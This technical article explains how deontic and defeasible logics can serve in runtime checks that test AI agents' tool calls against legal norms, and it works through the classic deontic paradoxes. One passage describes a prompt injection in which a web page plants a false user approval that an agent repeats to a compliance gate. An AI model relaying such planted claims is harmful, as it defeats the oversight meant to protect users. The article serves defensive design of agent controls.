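# Defeasible and deontic logic for checking agent actions against law at runtime

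## What a legal check on an agent's action must decide

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, for example to query a database, send an email or move money. Statutes, regulations and contracts govern many of these actions. One way to keep an agent compliant is a runtime check, which tests each proposed action against encoded norms before any tool carries it out. A norm is a rule that attaches an obligation, prohibition or permission to stated conditions.

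Checking an action against the law is difficult. Legal rules have exceptions, which have exceptions of their own. Two rules can apply to the same act and conflict, and some duties begin only when someone has broken another duty. Two branches of logic deal with these features. Deontic logic covers obligation and permission, and defeasible logic covers rules whose conclusions hold unless a contrary rule or an exception prevails. Researchers in AI and law combined the two for contracts and business processes well before language-model agents existed.

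### From proposal to verdict

A runtime check sits outside the model, between its decision and the tool, so that it can block an act the model has already chosen. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) explain in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that rules written into the agent's prompt make a violation less likely but cannot stop the act if the model goes ahead.

Suppose an agent decides to install a package on one of its company's servers. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype, AgenticRei, that intercepts such a call between the agent framework and the tool and reduces it to a triple of subject, action and resource (this agent, install, that host). The framework has already validated the call against the tool's schema, so the check works on typed fields and never has to interpret the model's prose. A logic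 engine then compares the triple with the stored norms and reaches a verdict without involving the language model. The software around the tool either lets the call run or withholds it and sends the agent a structured message about the violation. A timeout, an exception or a missing rule leads to refusal.

In this example the norms allow the installation but attach a duty to notify the company's chief information security officer. The agent receives the duty as text along with the tool's result, and a separate component records the deadline. A legal check needs at least four verdicts: allow, block, allow with a duty attached (as here), and refer to a human.

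Existing designs return different sets of verdicts. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) has allow, deny and approve, where "approve" suspends execution until a person authorises it, and it returns duties alongside the verdict. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) adds "modify" and pairs every verdict with a possibly empty set of duties. OASIS's access-control standard, *XACML v4.0*, returns Permit, Deny, Indeterminate or NotApplicable, with optional notices that carry either obligations or advice. AgenticRei has no separate verdict for referring an action to a person. Human approval arrives as a signed credential, which changes the facts and therefore the verdict.

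Sources disagree about how often to involve a human. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) advises organisations to set clear approval points for an agent's higher-risk activities. Kaptein and colleagues accept approval as one step that a rule engine can invoke, but they list three problems with it: a fleet of agents produces more requests than people can review, a reviewer short of time may approve requests without proper scrutiny, and the violation may already have happened in the steps before the request. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine that keeps tool calls within the user's intent, sends each denial back to the agent for correction, on the ground that escalation shifts the work of enforcement onto the user. That seems right when the norms settle the question and the agent only has to find another way to do the task. It doesn't help when two norms conflict and no rule ranks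 them, because the agent can't work out what the law is by replanning.

### Where the facts come from

After intercepting an agent's action, a legal check needs facts before it can reach a verdict. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate that accepts facts only from the results of real tool calls and the user's own messages, and ignores whatever the agent claims. Otherwise an attacker could plant the sentence "the user has approved this transfer" in a web page, the agent could repeat it, and the gate would treat it as an approval. Each user confirmation also covers only one attempt, so the agent has to ask again before retrying a failed call.

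Missing facts are as dangerous as false ones, and the form of the rule determines whether a missing fact makes the check wrongly block a call or wrongly allow it. In NOMOS, a rule that requires a confirmation blocks the call until the confirmation exists. A rule that forbids changes to basic-economy bookings blocks the call only if the gate has data showing that the booking is basic economy. If the cabin class is missing, the call passes without warning.

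Some of the facts a legal check needs concern what happened earlier. Reading a database is harmless, and emailing someone outside the company usually is too. Kaptein and colleagues point out that doing the first and then the second may leak data, which checking either step alone would not reveal.

Other conditions call for judgement rather than a fixed procedure. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline by comparing two timestamps, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement. Rhodes asked four language models to sort conditions into these two kinds. On clear cases they agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.92 to 0.99. On conditions drawn from the EU AI Act and from the rules of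 FINRA, the American brokerage regulator, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. On the rule-set of a working agent, all four models tended to make the dangerous error of treating judgements as mechanical checks. The error rates for that rule-set are uncertain because they rest on 24 judgement conditions and on reference labels that a language model assigned. The evidence that the models disagree is stronger, since they also disagreed on 53 FINRA rules that a human had sorted.

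The logics of legal rules take all of this as settled. They work out what follows from a set of facts, so a person or some other process has to supply premises such as "the conflict is material". If a premise is false, even a sound logic can reach a false conclusion. For example, given the false premise that a customer consented, it will correctly derive that the agent may use her data.

### The kinds of norm

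Most norms are conditionals. Gordon, Rotolo and Governatori (2009), in *Rules and Norms*, a survey of what legal rule languages need, write them in the form

if A₁, …, Aₙ then B

where the As are the conditions of application and B is the legal effect. When the effect guides conduct, the norm is a prescription, and a complete prescription names who must or may do what, in which circumstances, and in which mode. The mode is obligation (must), prohibition (must not) or permission (may). For a runtime check, the "who" and the "what" come from the intercepted call, the circumstances from the facts, and the mode from the norm.

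A prohibition is equivalent to an obligation to refrain, and some reasoners store it that way. A permission differs from both because nobody can violate it. In a check, a permission mostly serves to defeat a prohibition that would otherwise stop the act.

Constitutive rules define what counts as something in law. The sample contract in Lam and Hashmi (2017), *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML*, has both kinds of rule. One clause defines a "premium customer" as one who has spent more than $10,000, and another obliges the supplier to make goods available within one working day of an order. A prohibition applies only to what constitutive rules bring under it. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a norm forbids agents to read protected health information. A paediatric oncology record is covered only because one rule classes it as a health record and another classes health records as protected.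 If either rule is missing, the check will let the agent read the record, even if the ban itself is well drafted.

A check must handle exceptions and priorities when several norms apply to the same act. Joshi and colleagues imagine an organisation that prohibits the export of any dataset, a project whose members may export one particular dataset, and a regulatory override that permits export in response to a subpoena. A request can fall under all three. The check then needs a superiority relation, which states which of two conflicting rules prevails when both apply.

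Last, the check must decide whether there is a violation. Robaldo, Batsakis and colleagues (2023), in *Compliance checking on first-order knowledge with conflicting and compensatory norms*, infer a violation when an obligatory act does not take place or a prohibited act does. A violation can also trigger a new duty, called a contrary-to-duty obligation, which is a compensation if the law treats fulfilling it as repairing the breach. Robaldo and colleagues compare norms with records of acts, but a runtime check happens before the act, so it has to assume the act is done and determine whether a violation would result. This works for prohibitions but works badly for neglected obligations, because an agent that fails to act makes no call to intercept. The check can detect the omission only if something keeps a list of outstanding duties.

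### Conclusions that later facts can defeat

Legal reasoning, unlike classical logic, is not monotonic, which means that adding a premise can invalidate a conclusion that followed before. Lam and Hashmi give a small example from their contract, reduced to three rules: special orders get no discount, premium customers get a discount, and goods in promotion get no discount. The third rule outranks the second, and the second outranks the first.

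Suppose a supplier receives a special order. On that fact alone, the buyer gets no discount. The supplier then learns that the buyer is a premium customer, so the second rule applies and overrides the first, and the buyer gets the discount. Then the supplier learns that the goods are in promotion, and the buyer no longer gets the discount. The reasoning is non-monotonic because new facts changed the conclusion even though the earlier facts remained true.

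If Lam and Hashmi had written these rules as classical implications, the second fact would have produced a contradiction (discount and no discount), from which classical logic can derive any statement. Writing the exception into the rule ("a special order from someone who is not a premium customer gets no discount") would avoid the contradiction, but the reasoner would then have to prove that the buyer is not a premium customer before applying the rule, and often nobody has recorded that. A defeasible rule needs no such proof because it applies until something defeats it. If two applicable rules conflict and neither outranks the other, defeasible logic draws neither conclusion.

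The check has to run again for each call, because a call allowed this morning may not be allowed this afternoon if a new fact has arrived in between.

### A licence in four articles

A licence to evaluate a piece of software is a small example that contains most of these difficulties. Robaldo and colleagues simplified it from earlier work and used it to compare legal reasoners. In the version below, adapted for an agent, a vendor is the licensor and the agent acts for the licensee.

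- Article 1. The vendor grants the agent a licence to evaluate the product.
- Article 2. The agent must not publish its results unless the vendor approves. If it publishes them without approval, it must take the material down.
- Article 3. The agent must not publish comments on the evaluation, unless it has permission to publish the results.
- Article 4. If the agent has a commission to evaluate the product independently, it must publish the results.

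Robaldo and colleagues find eight norms in these articles: three prohibitions, three permissions and two obligations.

| Norm | Kind | Condition | Act | Relation to other norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Prohibition | none | evaluate the product | |
| 1b | Permission | the vendor has granted a licence | evaluate the product | overrides 1a |
| 2a | Prohibition | an evaluation has taken place | publish the results | |
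| 2b | Permission | the vendor approves publication | publish the results | overrides 2a |
| 2c | Obligation | the agent has published without approval | remove the results | compensates for a breach of 2a |
| 3a | Prohibition | an evaluation has taken place | publish comments | |
| 3b | Permission | the agent may publish the results | publish comments | overrides 3a |
| 4a | Obligation | the agent has a commission for an independent evaluation | publish the results | overrides 2a |

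Two entries go beyond the licence's wording. Norm 1a, the background ban without which the licence would be pointless, does not appear in Article 1. The ranking of 4a above 2a is also missing from the text. If the agent has a commission but no approval, Article 2 forbids it to publish and Article 4 requires it to. Robaldo and colleagues give 4a priority and acknowledge that they added this ranking themselves. Without it, no rule would settle which norm prevails. Anyone who encodes a contract will find such gaps, and a programmer who fills one is making a legal decision.

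Norm 2c is needed even in a system that blocks forbidden calls, because an employee can publish the results by hand, or the check can act on a false record of approval. The agent then has to determine that it must remove the material. The condition in norm 3b is itself a permission, so the check must decide about results before it can decide about comments.

Robaldo and colleagues defend the example by noting that it covers every type of rule in a library of about 1,000 encoded rules from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and adds compensation, which the library lacks. The example's major omission is time. An earlier version gave the licensee 24 hours to remove the material. Robaldo and colleagues dropped the limit and read every norm at a single moment, "now". A licensee who has published without approval and has also removed the material therefore counts as compliant, whether the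 removal came after ten minutes or a month.

### What the rule language must express

Gordon and colleagues wrote their requirements for languages that transfer legal rules between systems. Most of these requirements also apply, with some changes, to a check made before an agent acts. The two exceptions are weighing factors, such as a work's educational value when a court considers fair use, and using values to break ties between rules. Both require judgement, so the check should receive their results as given facts or as a human's decision. The remaining requirements can be reduced to eight.

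1. A separate rule for each provision. A general rule and an exception from another section of the statute stay apart in the code, so that a refusal can cite its clause and an amendment touches only the rule it amends.
2. The standing of each rule: its jurisdiction, the authority that issued it, and the dates on which it is in force. Abrogated rules stay on file, since they may still govern what an agent did before the abrogation.
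3. Constitutive rules, whose conclusions feed the conditions of other rules.
4. Obligation, prohibition and permission as distinct effects, including a duty that comes attached to a permission.
5. Exceptions and priorities, whether they rest on specificity, on the rank of the authority or on the date of enactment, and a distinct result for the case in which no priority applies.
6. Violations that have not happened yet. The language must let a check work out which norms the act would breach and which reparative duties the breach would trigger, and then what follows if the agent neglects those too.
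7. Duration. A duty to compensate for damage lasts until some later event ends it, whereas a ban on smoking in a public office binds a person only while that person is inside.
8. An exact semantics, so that the same norms and the same facts always give the same verdict.

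## Paradoxes that break simple encodings of obligation

Standard deontic logic (SDL) gives obligation an exact semantics, the last of those eight requirements. It is a tidied version of a system that the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright proposed in 1951, and logicians still compare later systems with it. But they have found short sets of everyday norms from which SDL derives absurd duties or a contradiction. Data protection and contract law contain norms with the same structure, so a checker built on SDL would return wrong verdicts in ordinary cases.

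### Axioms and ideal worlds

SDL adds one operator to classical propositional logic: O, read "it is obligatory that". A prohibition of p is O(¬p), and a permission of p is ¬O(¬p). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets it out, the system has three principles of its own:

- K: O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)). If a conditional is obligatory and its first half is obligatory, so is its second half.
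- NC ("no conflicts"): O(p) → ¬O(¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and prohibited.
- NEC: if p is a theorem, O(p) is a theorem too.

The arrow is the material conditional, which is true whenever its first half is false. That will matter shortly.

Two further principles follow, and they cause most of the problems below. Under inheritance (RM), if p → q is a theorem, so is O(p) → O(q), because NEC turns p → q into O(p → q) and K then distributes the O. Under aggregation (C), O(p) and O(q) together imply O(p ∧ q). This is proved by applying RM to the tautology p → (q → (p ∧ q)), then K.

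In SDL's possible-worlds semantics, each world has a set of ideal worlds, and O(p) is true at a world when p holds in all of its ideal worlds. SDL requires at least one ideal world, and NC holds because p and ¬p can't both be true there. No ideal world contains a violation, so the semantics suits a law that everybody obeys but is poorly suited to expressing what an agent should do after a breach.

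Suppose a checker stores norms as SDL formulas and adds the facts. It blocks an act when it can derive that the act is prohibited, passes derived obligations to the agent as instructions, and records a breach when something obligatory does not happen.

### Chisholm's four sentences

In Roderick Chisholm's 1963 puzzle, a man called Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go.

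These sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. An encoding should preserve both properties. A data-retention policy can have the same structure:

- The agent must delete a customer's file.
- It must be that if the agent deletes the file, it confirms the deletion to the customer.
- If the agent doesn't delete the file, it must not confirm a deletion.
- The agent has not deleted the file.

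The third item is a contrary-to-duty obligation. The difficulty is where to put the O in the two conditionals.

| Encoding of the two conditionals | Derived instruction | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| O(delete → confirm) and ¬delete → O(¬confirm) | confirm, and do not confirm | The norms and the fact are inconsistent |
| O(delete → confirm) and O(¬delete → ¬confirm) | confirm | The contrary-to-duty norm follows from O(delete) |
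| delete → O(confirm) and ¬delete → O(¬confirm) | do not confirm | The duty to confirm follows from ¬delete |

The encoding in the top row stays closest to the English. It fails like this:

1. O(delete) (norm)
2. O(delete → confirm) (norm)
3. ¬delete → O(¬confirm) (norm)
4. ¬delete (fact)
5. O(confirm) (from 1 and 2 by K)
6. O(¬confirm) (from 3 and 4 by modus ponens)
7. ¬O(¬confirm) (from 5 by NC)

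Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, so the checker could now justify blocking any call, or allowing it.

Putting the O in front of both conditionals removes the contradiction, but O(¬delete → ¬confirm) now follows from O(delete) alone. In any world where the agent deletes the file, every conditional of the form ¬delete → X is true, so by RM, O(delete) implies O(¬delete → X) for any X, including confirm. The contrary-to-duty norm therefore adds nothing, and the checker cannot derive O(¬confirm) from the fact that the file wasn't deleted. It still derives O(confirm) by K, and so requires the agent to tell the customer that it has deleted a file it still holds.

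Putting the O inside both conditionals looks most like ordinary if-then code, and it gives the right instruction here. The fault is in the other conditional. Because the agent hasn't deleted the file, delete → O(confirm) is true regardless of the law, and so is delete → O(¬confirm). Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, reject this definition of conditional duty on that ground. A runtime check has to ask which duties a proposed deletion would bring with it. If it reads the answer off conditionals that are true today, it can "prove" any duty at all. (The remaining combination, delete → O(confirm) with O(¬delete → ¬confirm), makes both conditionals redundant.)

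According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone now accepts Chisholm's point that no combination of a one-place obligation operator and the material conditional faithfully represents a contrary-to-duty norm.

### A duty to disclose

James Forrester's 1984 example needs only one conditional. Doe must not kill his mother, but if he does, he must kill her gently. Killing gently is killing, so if Doe kills his mother, it follows in SDL that he must kill her.

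The legal version is a confidentiality rule with a fallback. The agent must not disclose certain data. If it does disclose them, it must disclose them encrypted. Suppose the agent proposes to disclose, and the checker assumes the act done to see what follows:

1. O(¬disclose) (norm)
2. disclose → O(disclose encrypted) (norm)
3. disclose (the proposed act)
4. O(disclose encrypted) (from 2 and 3)
5. disclose encrypted → disclose (true by definition)
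6. O(disclose encrypted) → O(disclose) (from 5 by RM)
7. O(disclose) (from 4 and 6)
8. ¬O(¬disclose) (from 7 by NC, contradicting 1)

By line 7, the agent has a duty to disclose merely because it proposed to disclose. A programmer who sees the contradiction on line 8 might switch off NC, but the duty on line 7 would remain.

A drafter can avoid this result by attaching the duty only to the manner, as in disclose → O(encrypt), where "encrypt" means that the data are in encrypted form. Data can be encrypted without being disclosed, so line 5 has no counterpart and the derivation stops. This works when the manner is separate from the act. Killing gently is harder to split, because the gentleness cannot exist without the killing. Someone also has to check every norm for the problem by hand, and a missed case produces no warning until the facts trigger it.

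### Notify, or delete the log

Alf Ross pointed out in 1941 that a duty to mail a letter seems to entail a duty to mail it or burn it. Take an agent that must notify customers of a security incident:

1. O(notify) (norm)
2. notify → (notify ∨ delete the log) (tautology)
3. O(notify ∨ delete the log) (from 1 and 2 by RM)

An agent that notifies nobody and deletes the log has fulfilled the obligation on line 3.

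Defenders of RM think this is harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Føllesdal and Hilpinen (1971) attributed the paradox to an elementary confusion. Castañeda (1981) explained it by how people talk, since nobody who knows that John must mail the letter would say only that he must mail it or burn it. The duty on line 1 also still holds, so the agent has breached it, along with any norm that prohibits deleting logs.

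For a checker whose only output is "allow" or "block", the defenders are right. Anyone who breaches the duty on line 3 has also breached the duty on line 1, so the extra obligation never causes a new refusal, and it excuses nothing. The reply is weaker for a check that reports duties. AgenticRei, for instance, hands duties to the agent as text. A checker that handed over line 3 would be offering the agent a choice that the law does not give it. One that scored agents by the share of duties they fulfil would give credit for destroying evidence. And if the customers waive notification, the checker has to withdraw line 3 together with line 1, which means keeping track of where each derived duty came from. Reporting only the norms that somebody wrote avoids all this. (Permissions with an "or" in them raise a separate puzzle, free choice permission.)

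The defenders also assume that no other duty conflicts with the duty to notify. When one does, the extra "or" causes real problems, as the section on conflicting duties shows.

### Circumstances that turn into duties

RM also makes each part of an obligatory conjunction obligatory. Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan paradox of 1958 uses the sentence "Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed". If we write this as O(help ∧ robbed), SDL derives O(robbed), which means that Smith ought to have been robbed. Some philosophers answer that the sentence is a conditional (if someone has robbed Smith, Jones ought to help him) and that RM does not cause the paradox.

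Robaldo and colleagues ran into the same problem when they encoded the evaluation licence. In first-order logic, which uses predicates to describe individuals, they need three predicates to describe an act of publishing: x publishes r, x is a licensee, and r is a result. If an obligation operator covers all three, it distributes over them and creates three obligations: x must publish r, x must be a licensee, and r must be a result. When the licence expires, a checker would record a breach because x is no longer a licensee. They note that the operators of LegalRuleML, the OASIS standard for writing legal rules in XML, have the same defect, and that the standard's technical committee was still discussing solutions.

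They consider several solutions. In Arg2P, a reasoner that weighs arguments for and against a conclusion, an operator can cover only one predicate, so they move the circumstances into the rule's conditions: if x is a licensee, r is a result, and so on, then O(publish). This is the conditional reading of the Good Samaritan, and it resembles the repair for encrypted disclosure. They reject fusing everything into one long predicate, publishResultsOfEvaluationByLicensee(x, r), because it would no longer match the vocabulary that different reasoners share. Changing the operator's semantics so that it stops distributing might work, but they warn that this change could produce other odd results.

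Some programmers find it easiest to do without the obligation operator. They represent each act as an individual e and write obligatory(e) as an ordinary predicate, with licensee(x) as a separate fact about the person who performs e. An ordinary predicate has no built-in inference rules, so "obligatory" does not distribute over conjunction or implication as the operator does. For the same reason, e can be both obligatory and prohibited unless the programmer writes a rule against it.

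### How much inheritance the law needs

RM, the inheritance rule, causes the problems with disclosure, the log and the licensee, which is a reason to drop it. Lou Goble has defended inheritance with the example of a law against camping on public streets at any time. Someone who camped on Thursday night would have a weak defense in saying that the law doesn't mention Thursday night, and inheritance derives the specific prohibition from the general one. John Broome replies that the camper has broken the general law, so no separate law about Thursdays is needed.

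Governatori and Mullins (2019), in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, agree with Broome. If a second norm permits camping on Tuesdays, strict inheritance still turns the general ban into a ban on Tuesday camping, which contradicts the permission. They conclude that inheritance in law is at most a defeasible rule, under which a duty extends to its logical consequences unless a more specific norm prevents it. In another example, campers must not light fires and park rangers must light theirs with a gas burner. If both norms apply to one person, they do not formally conflict until something links gas burners to fires. The defeasible rule provides this link, and the ranking of the two norms then decides which prevails.

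A runtime check can work with even less. It assumes the proposed act takes place and works out what else is then true. If someone camps on Thursday, for example, it follows that they camp. The check compares that fact with the ban as written and finds a breach. It infers facts from other facts, so it doesn't have to derive a duty under one description of the act from a duty under another. The Tuesday permission still needs a way to defeat the ban, but RM would not have provided one.

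### Conflicting duties

Suppose a statute requires the agent to notify customers, and a court order forbids it to notify anyone. SDL can't represent this conflict, because no ideal world could satisfy both norms. O(notify) and O(¬notify) contradict each other by NC, so a checker that stores both can derive any conclusion. The same happens with the evaluation licence if the agent has a commission and no approval, unless someone supplies the missing priority.

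Deleting NC looks like the obvious remedy. It makes matters no better:

1. O(notify) (statute)
2. O(¬notify) (court order)
3. O(notify ∨ delete the log) (from 1 by RM)
4. O((notify ∨ delete the log) ∧ ¬notify) (from 2 and 3 by C)
5. O(delete the log) (from 4 by RM)

Line 3 is Ross's supposedly harmless duty to notify or delete the log. Since notification is also prohibited, the agent must delete the log. The same argument works for any other act, so every act is both obligatory and prohibited. The checker then blocks every act and records a breach for every act the agent omits. Logicians call this deontic explosion. In terms of worlds, dropping NC allows the set of ideal worlds to be empty, and every statement is true in all members of an empty set.

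Two obligations can conflict without contradicting each other. Governatori and Mullins cite a 1990 shipping case, *J Lauritzen A.S. v Wijsmuller B.V.* The defendants planned to serve two contracts with two ships, and one ship sank. They could no longer perform both contracts, but the court still held them in breach of the plaintiff's contract and awarded damages. Governatori and Mullins conclude that both obligations stood, each with its own duty to compensate. SDL can represent both obligations consistently as long as it doesn't link obligation to possibility. But C merges them into a single obligation to do the impossible, so adding the principle that whatever is obligatory is possible again produces a contradiction.

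Stopping the explosion requires giving up C, weakening RM, or abandoning the classical rule that a contradiction entails everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes systems of each kind, all of which fail to support some reasonable inferences about duties unrelated to the conflict. Suppose the agent caught between the statute and the court order must also file a report, and must see to it that if it files the report, it attaches the log. The agent must therefore attach the log, but none of these systems allows that inference. Adaptive logics do better because they suspend the SDL principles only for the obligations that are in conflict.

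*Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) uses a logic called BDL for data in RDF, the web standard for storing facts as triples. BDL keeps C. It also splits an obligatory conjunction into its parts, so it doesn't help with the licensee problem. The RDF version also has a rule that derives O(q) from O(p ∨ q) and O(¬p). A system with that rule can't allow Ross's inference, because the court order would then again produce a duty to delete the log.

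### Conditional obligation as a basic notion

Dyadic deontic logic deals with Chisholm's puzzle by taking conditional obligation as primitive. O(q | p) means "given p, q is obligatory", and an unconditional duty is one that holds given any tautology. Bengt Hansson's (1969) semantics ranks worlds from better to worse, and O(q | p) is true when q holds in all the best worlds where p holds.

The retention policy no longer causes a contradiction. The best worlds are those in which the agent deletes the file and confirms, followed by those in which it does neither, then those in which it does only one. All three norms are true under this ranking, and they are consistent with the file not having been deleted. The confidentiality rule also works. The best worlds contain no disclosure, and the best worlds with a disclosure are those in which it is encrypted, so there is no longer an unconditional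 duty to disclose.

The price concerns detachment, the step from a conditional norm to an actual duty. There are two kinds:

- Factual detachment: from p and O(q | p), infer O(q).
- Deontic detachment: from O(p) and O(q | p), infer O(q).

A logic that accepts both deontic and factual detachment reproduces Chisholm's contradiction: the agent must confirm, because it ought to have deleted the file, and must not confirm, because it hasn't. Hansson's semantics validates deontic detachment but blocks factual detachment. A checker built on it can therefore contain the rule that confirmation is wrong if the file is undeleted, and detect that the file is undeleted, yet derive no duty not to confirm. Instead, it derives an unconditional duty to confirm, since the best worlds contain a confirmation. The norms are now consistent, but the checker gives the same bad instruction as before. Engesser and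 Ciabattoni also identify factual detachment as the weak point of logics that rank worlds.

Many who favour deontic detachment also accept a restricted form of factual detachment, which infers O(q) from O(q | p) only once p is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. This rule suits a runtime check rather well. While a disclosure is only a proposal, the agent can still refrain, so the ban applies and the fallback duty to encrypt stays conditional. After an employee has published the results of an evaluation, the publication is settled and the duty to remove them takes effect. However, O(disclose | disclose) is trivially true in Hansson's semantics, so after a disclosure the restricted rule derives O(disclose), which contradicts the ban. The ban therefore has to lapse, and the checker must record the violation separately.

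Other logicians keep factual detachment and drop deontic detachment, using a conditional stronger than the material one. Forrester's case is awkward for them because, if Doe is going to kill his mother, they must say he really ought to kill her gently, even though he could still decide not to kill her.

### Norms as pairs

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, addresses a different problem. A command such as "close the door" is neither true nor false, so it is a mistake for a logic to treat norms as true statements. In their system, a norm is a pair (a, x), meaning that x is required given a. The system takes facts as input and outputs the obligations that the pairs produce, so factual detachment is its basic operation.

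Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the rules for deriving new pairs from old ones:

- Strengthening the input: from (a, x), derive (b, x) if b entails a.
- Weakening the output: from (a, x), derive (a, y) if x entails y.
- Conjunction of outputs: from (a, x) and (a, y), derive (a, x ∧ y).
- Disjunction of inputs: from (a, x) and (b, x), derive (a ∨ b, x).
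- Cumulative transitivity: from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y), derive (a, y).

The paradoxes that return depend on which of these rules a designer adopts. With ⊤ for "no condition", the retention policy becomes (⊤, delete), (delete, confirm) and (¬delete, ¬confirm). If the input is ¬delete, then without cumulative transitivity the output contains "delete" and "do not confirm". This is correct, because the agent has neglected its duty to delete and now has a duty not to confirm. With cumulative transitivity, (⊤, delete) and (delete, confirm) yield (⊤, confirm). Strengthening the input then gives (¬delete, confirm), so the output contains both "confirm" and "do not confirm".

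Wiles gives a plainer example of the same rule failing. The rule lets you infer "you should eat plenty" from "you should work out daily" and "if you work out daily, you should eat plenty", even if you never exercise. He repairs this with a rule that keeps the outputs together, so you can infer only "you should work out and eat plenty". The repair works only if you don't then weaken the output, because "work out and eat plenty" entails "eat plenty". Wiles's code also provides a function for weakening outputs.

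Ross's paradox comes from weakening the output, so a system that includes that rule still has the paradox. The confidentiality rule causes a worse problem. Its pairs are (⊤, ¬disclose) and (disclose, disclose encrypted). On the input "disclose", they produce a contradictory output, and weakening then derives every possible duty from the contradiction. In 2001, Makinson and van der Torre handled such cases by adding constraints, which set norms aside until the output is consistent with the facts. After a disclosure, the ban is set aside and the duty to encrypt remains, so here too the checker must record the breach separately.

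Wiles's implementation does not go this far. His test case is a set of regulations under which a cottage must have neither a fence nor a dog, but if it has a dog, it must have both a fence and a warning sign. Once there is a dog, one norm forbids a fence and another requires it. Wiles does not implement a way to determine what the owner must then do, although he notes that formal methods are needed most for reasoning after a violation.

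Input/output logic has nevertheless supported large encodings, such as the library of about 1,000 GDPR rules mentioned earlier, which uses a variant of it. Its main expressive limitation is that an obligation exists only as output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this makes it unclear how to negate obligations, combine them with other statements or nest them, as in "it is permissible that p is obligatory". A checker for the evaluation licence would face this problem with Article 3, which makes one permission the condition of another. A programmer can run the logic in stages and feed the results back in, but the program then handles the staging outside the logic.

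### Simpler contents

Engesser and Ciabattoni restrict the language so that an obligation or prohibition can apply only to an atomic content, such as "notify", or to another norm. O(notify ∨ delete the log) is therefore not a well-formed formula, so Ross's inference can't arise. The restriction also rules out obligations that cover a conjunction. Conditional norms are represented explicitly and produce a duty when their condition holds. An act can be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction. Testing whether a set of these formulas is consistent is NP-complete, the same worst-case complexity as in classical propositional logic.

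The restriction leaves more work to whoever writes the norms. To encode a statute that requires notice to the regulator or to the customer, they must add a new atom, "give notice", and rules that define what counts as giving it. They must also state, as a fact about acts, that encrypted disclosure is disclosure, because the logic does not connect "disclose encrypted" with "disclose". Otherwise, an agent could send the data out encrypted without triggering the ban on disclosure.

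## Reiter's default logic and its use in Catala

Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, extends classical logic with rules that apply when their conditions hold and nothing known contradicts them. It can therefore handle exceptions, which a better obligation operator doesn't help with, but it has no notion of duty. Catala, a programming language for tax and benefits law, turns a simplified version of this logic into ordinary code. This makes it appealing for runtime checks, although programmers have to build duties and breaches themselves.

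### Defaults and extensions

A default has the form

α : β / γ

where α is the prerequisite, β the justification and γ the consequence. If you have derived α, and β is consistent with your conclusions, you may conclude γ. The evaluation licence's ban on publishing could be written as

evaluated : ¬approved / banned

An agent that has evaluated the product is banned from publishing unless its conclusions include the vendor's approval.

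A default theory consists of a set of facts W and a set of defaults D. Reiter called an acceptable set of conclusions an extension. To test whether a set E is an extension:

1. Start with the facts in W.
2. Add everything that follows from them in classical logic.
3. Add γ for every default whose α you already have, provided that E does not contain ¬β.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing new appears.

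If the result is exactly E, E is an extension. Step 3 compares β with the whole of E because a later conclusion can contradict the β of a default applied earlier.

Suppose the agent has evaluated the product and holds a commission for an independent evaluation, and nobody has ranked Article 4 above Article 2. The two articles can be reduced to defaults about a single statement (ignoring for now that Article 4 imposes a duty):

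- Article 2: evaluated : ¬may publish / ¬may publish
- Article 4: commission : may publish / may publish

If E consists of the facts, "¬may publish" and their consequences, the first default applies and E blocks the second, so the procedure returns E. The facts plus "may publish" pass the test in the same way. The facts alone fail it because they block neither default, so the procedure adds both consequences. The theory therefore has two extensions, and the agent may publish in one but not in the other.

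A credulous reasoner accepts anything that holds in at least one extension, so it could justify either allowing or blocking the publication. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what holds in every extension, and here it concludes nothing about publishing. For a gate, the sceptical reading is safer, but it requires a verdict for "no conclusion". (Both kinds of reasoning are harder in the worst case than classical propositional logic.)

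Some theories have no extension. For example, a default might bar a claim if it is consistent to assume that the claim isn't barred. If E doesn't contain the bar, the default adds it. If E contains the bar, the default no longer applies and nothing supports the bar. Reiter proved that a theory always has an extension when each default's justification is the same as its consequence, as in the two articles above.

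### Lawsky's case for default logic in statutes

Prioritised default logic ranks the defaults, so that the higher-ranked one prevails when two conflict. Sarah Lawsky, an American tax scholar, uses a variant of it. In *A Logic for Statutes* (2017), she argues that applying a statute is not plain logical deduction, even after courts have settled what its words mean. Her main example is section 163 of the Internal Revenue Code, which allows a tax deduction for interest, denies individuals the deduction for personal interest, and then exempts qualifying home-mortgage interest from the denial.

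Default logic keeps each rule separate and states which one prevails. A single classical formula could give the same results by allowing an individual to deduct interest if it is not personal or if it is qualifying mortgage interest. But that formula corresponds to no provision in the statute, and it hides the decision about which provision prevails. Lawsky thinks a formalisation should make that decision explicit. She expects default logic to make statutes easier to translate into code and to help drafters find errors.

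She argues that rules written in default logic stay closer to the statute's text and are easier to maintain. This doesn't show that classical logic gives wrong answers, and a compiler could turn ranked defaults into ordinary conditions without changing any answer.

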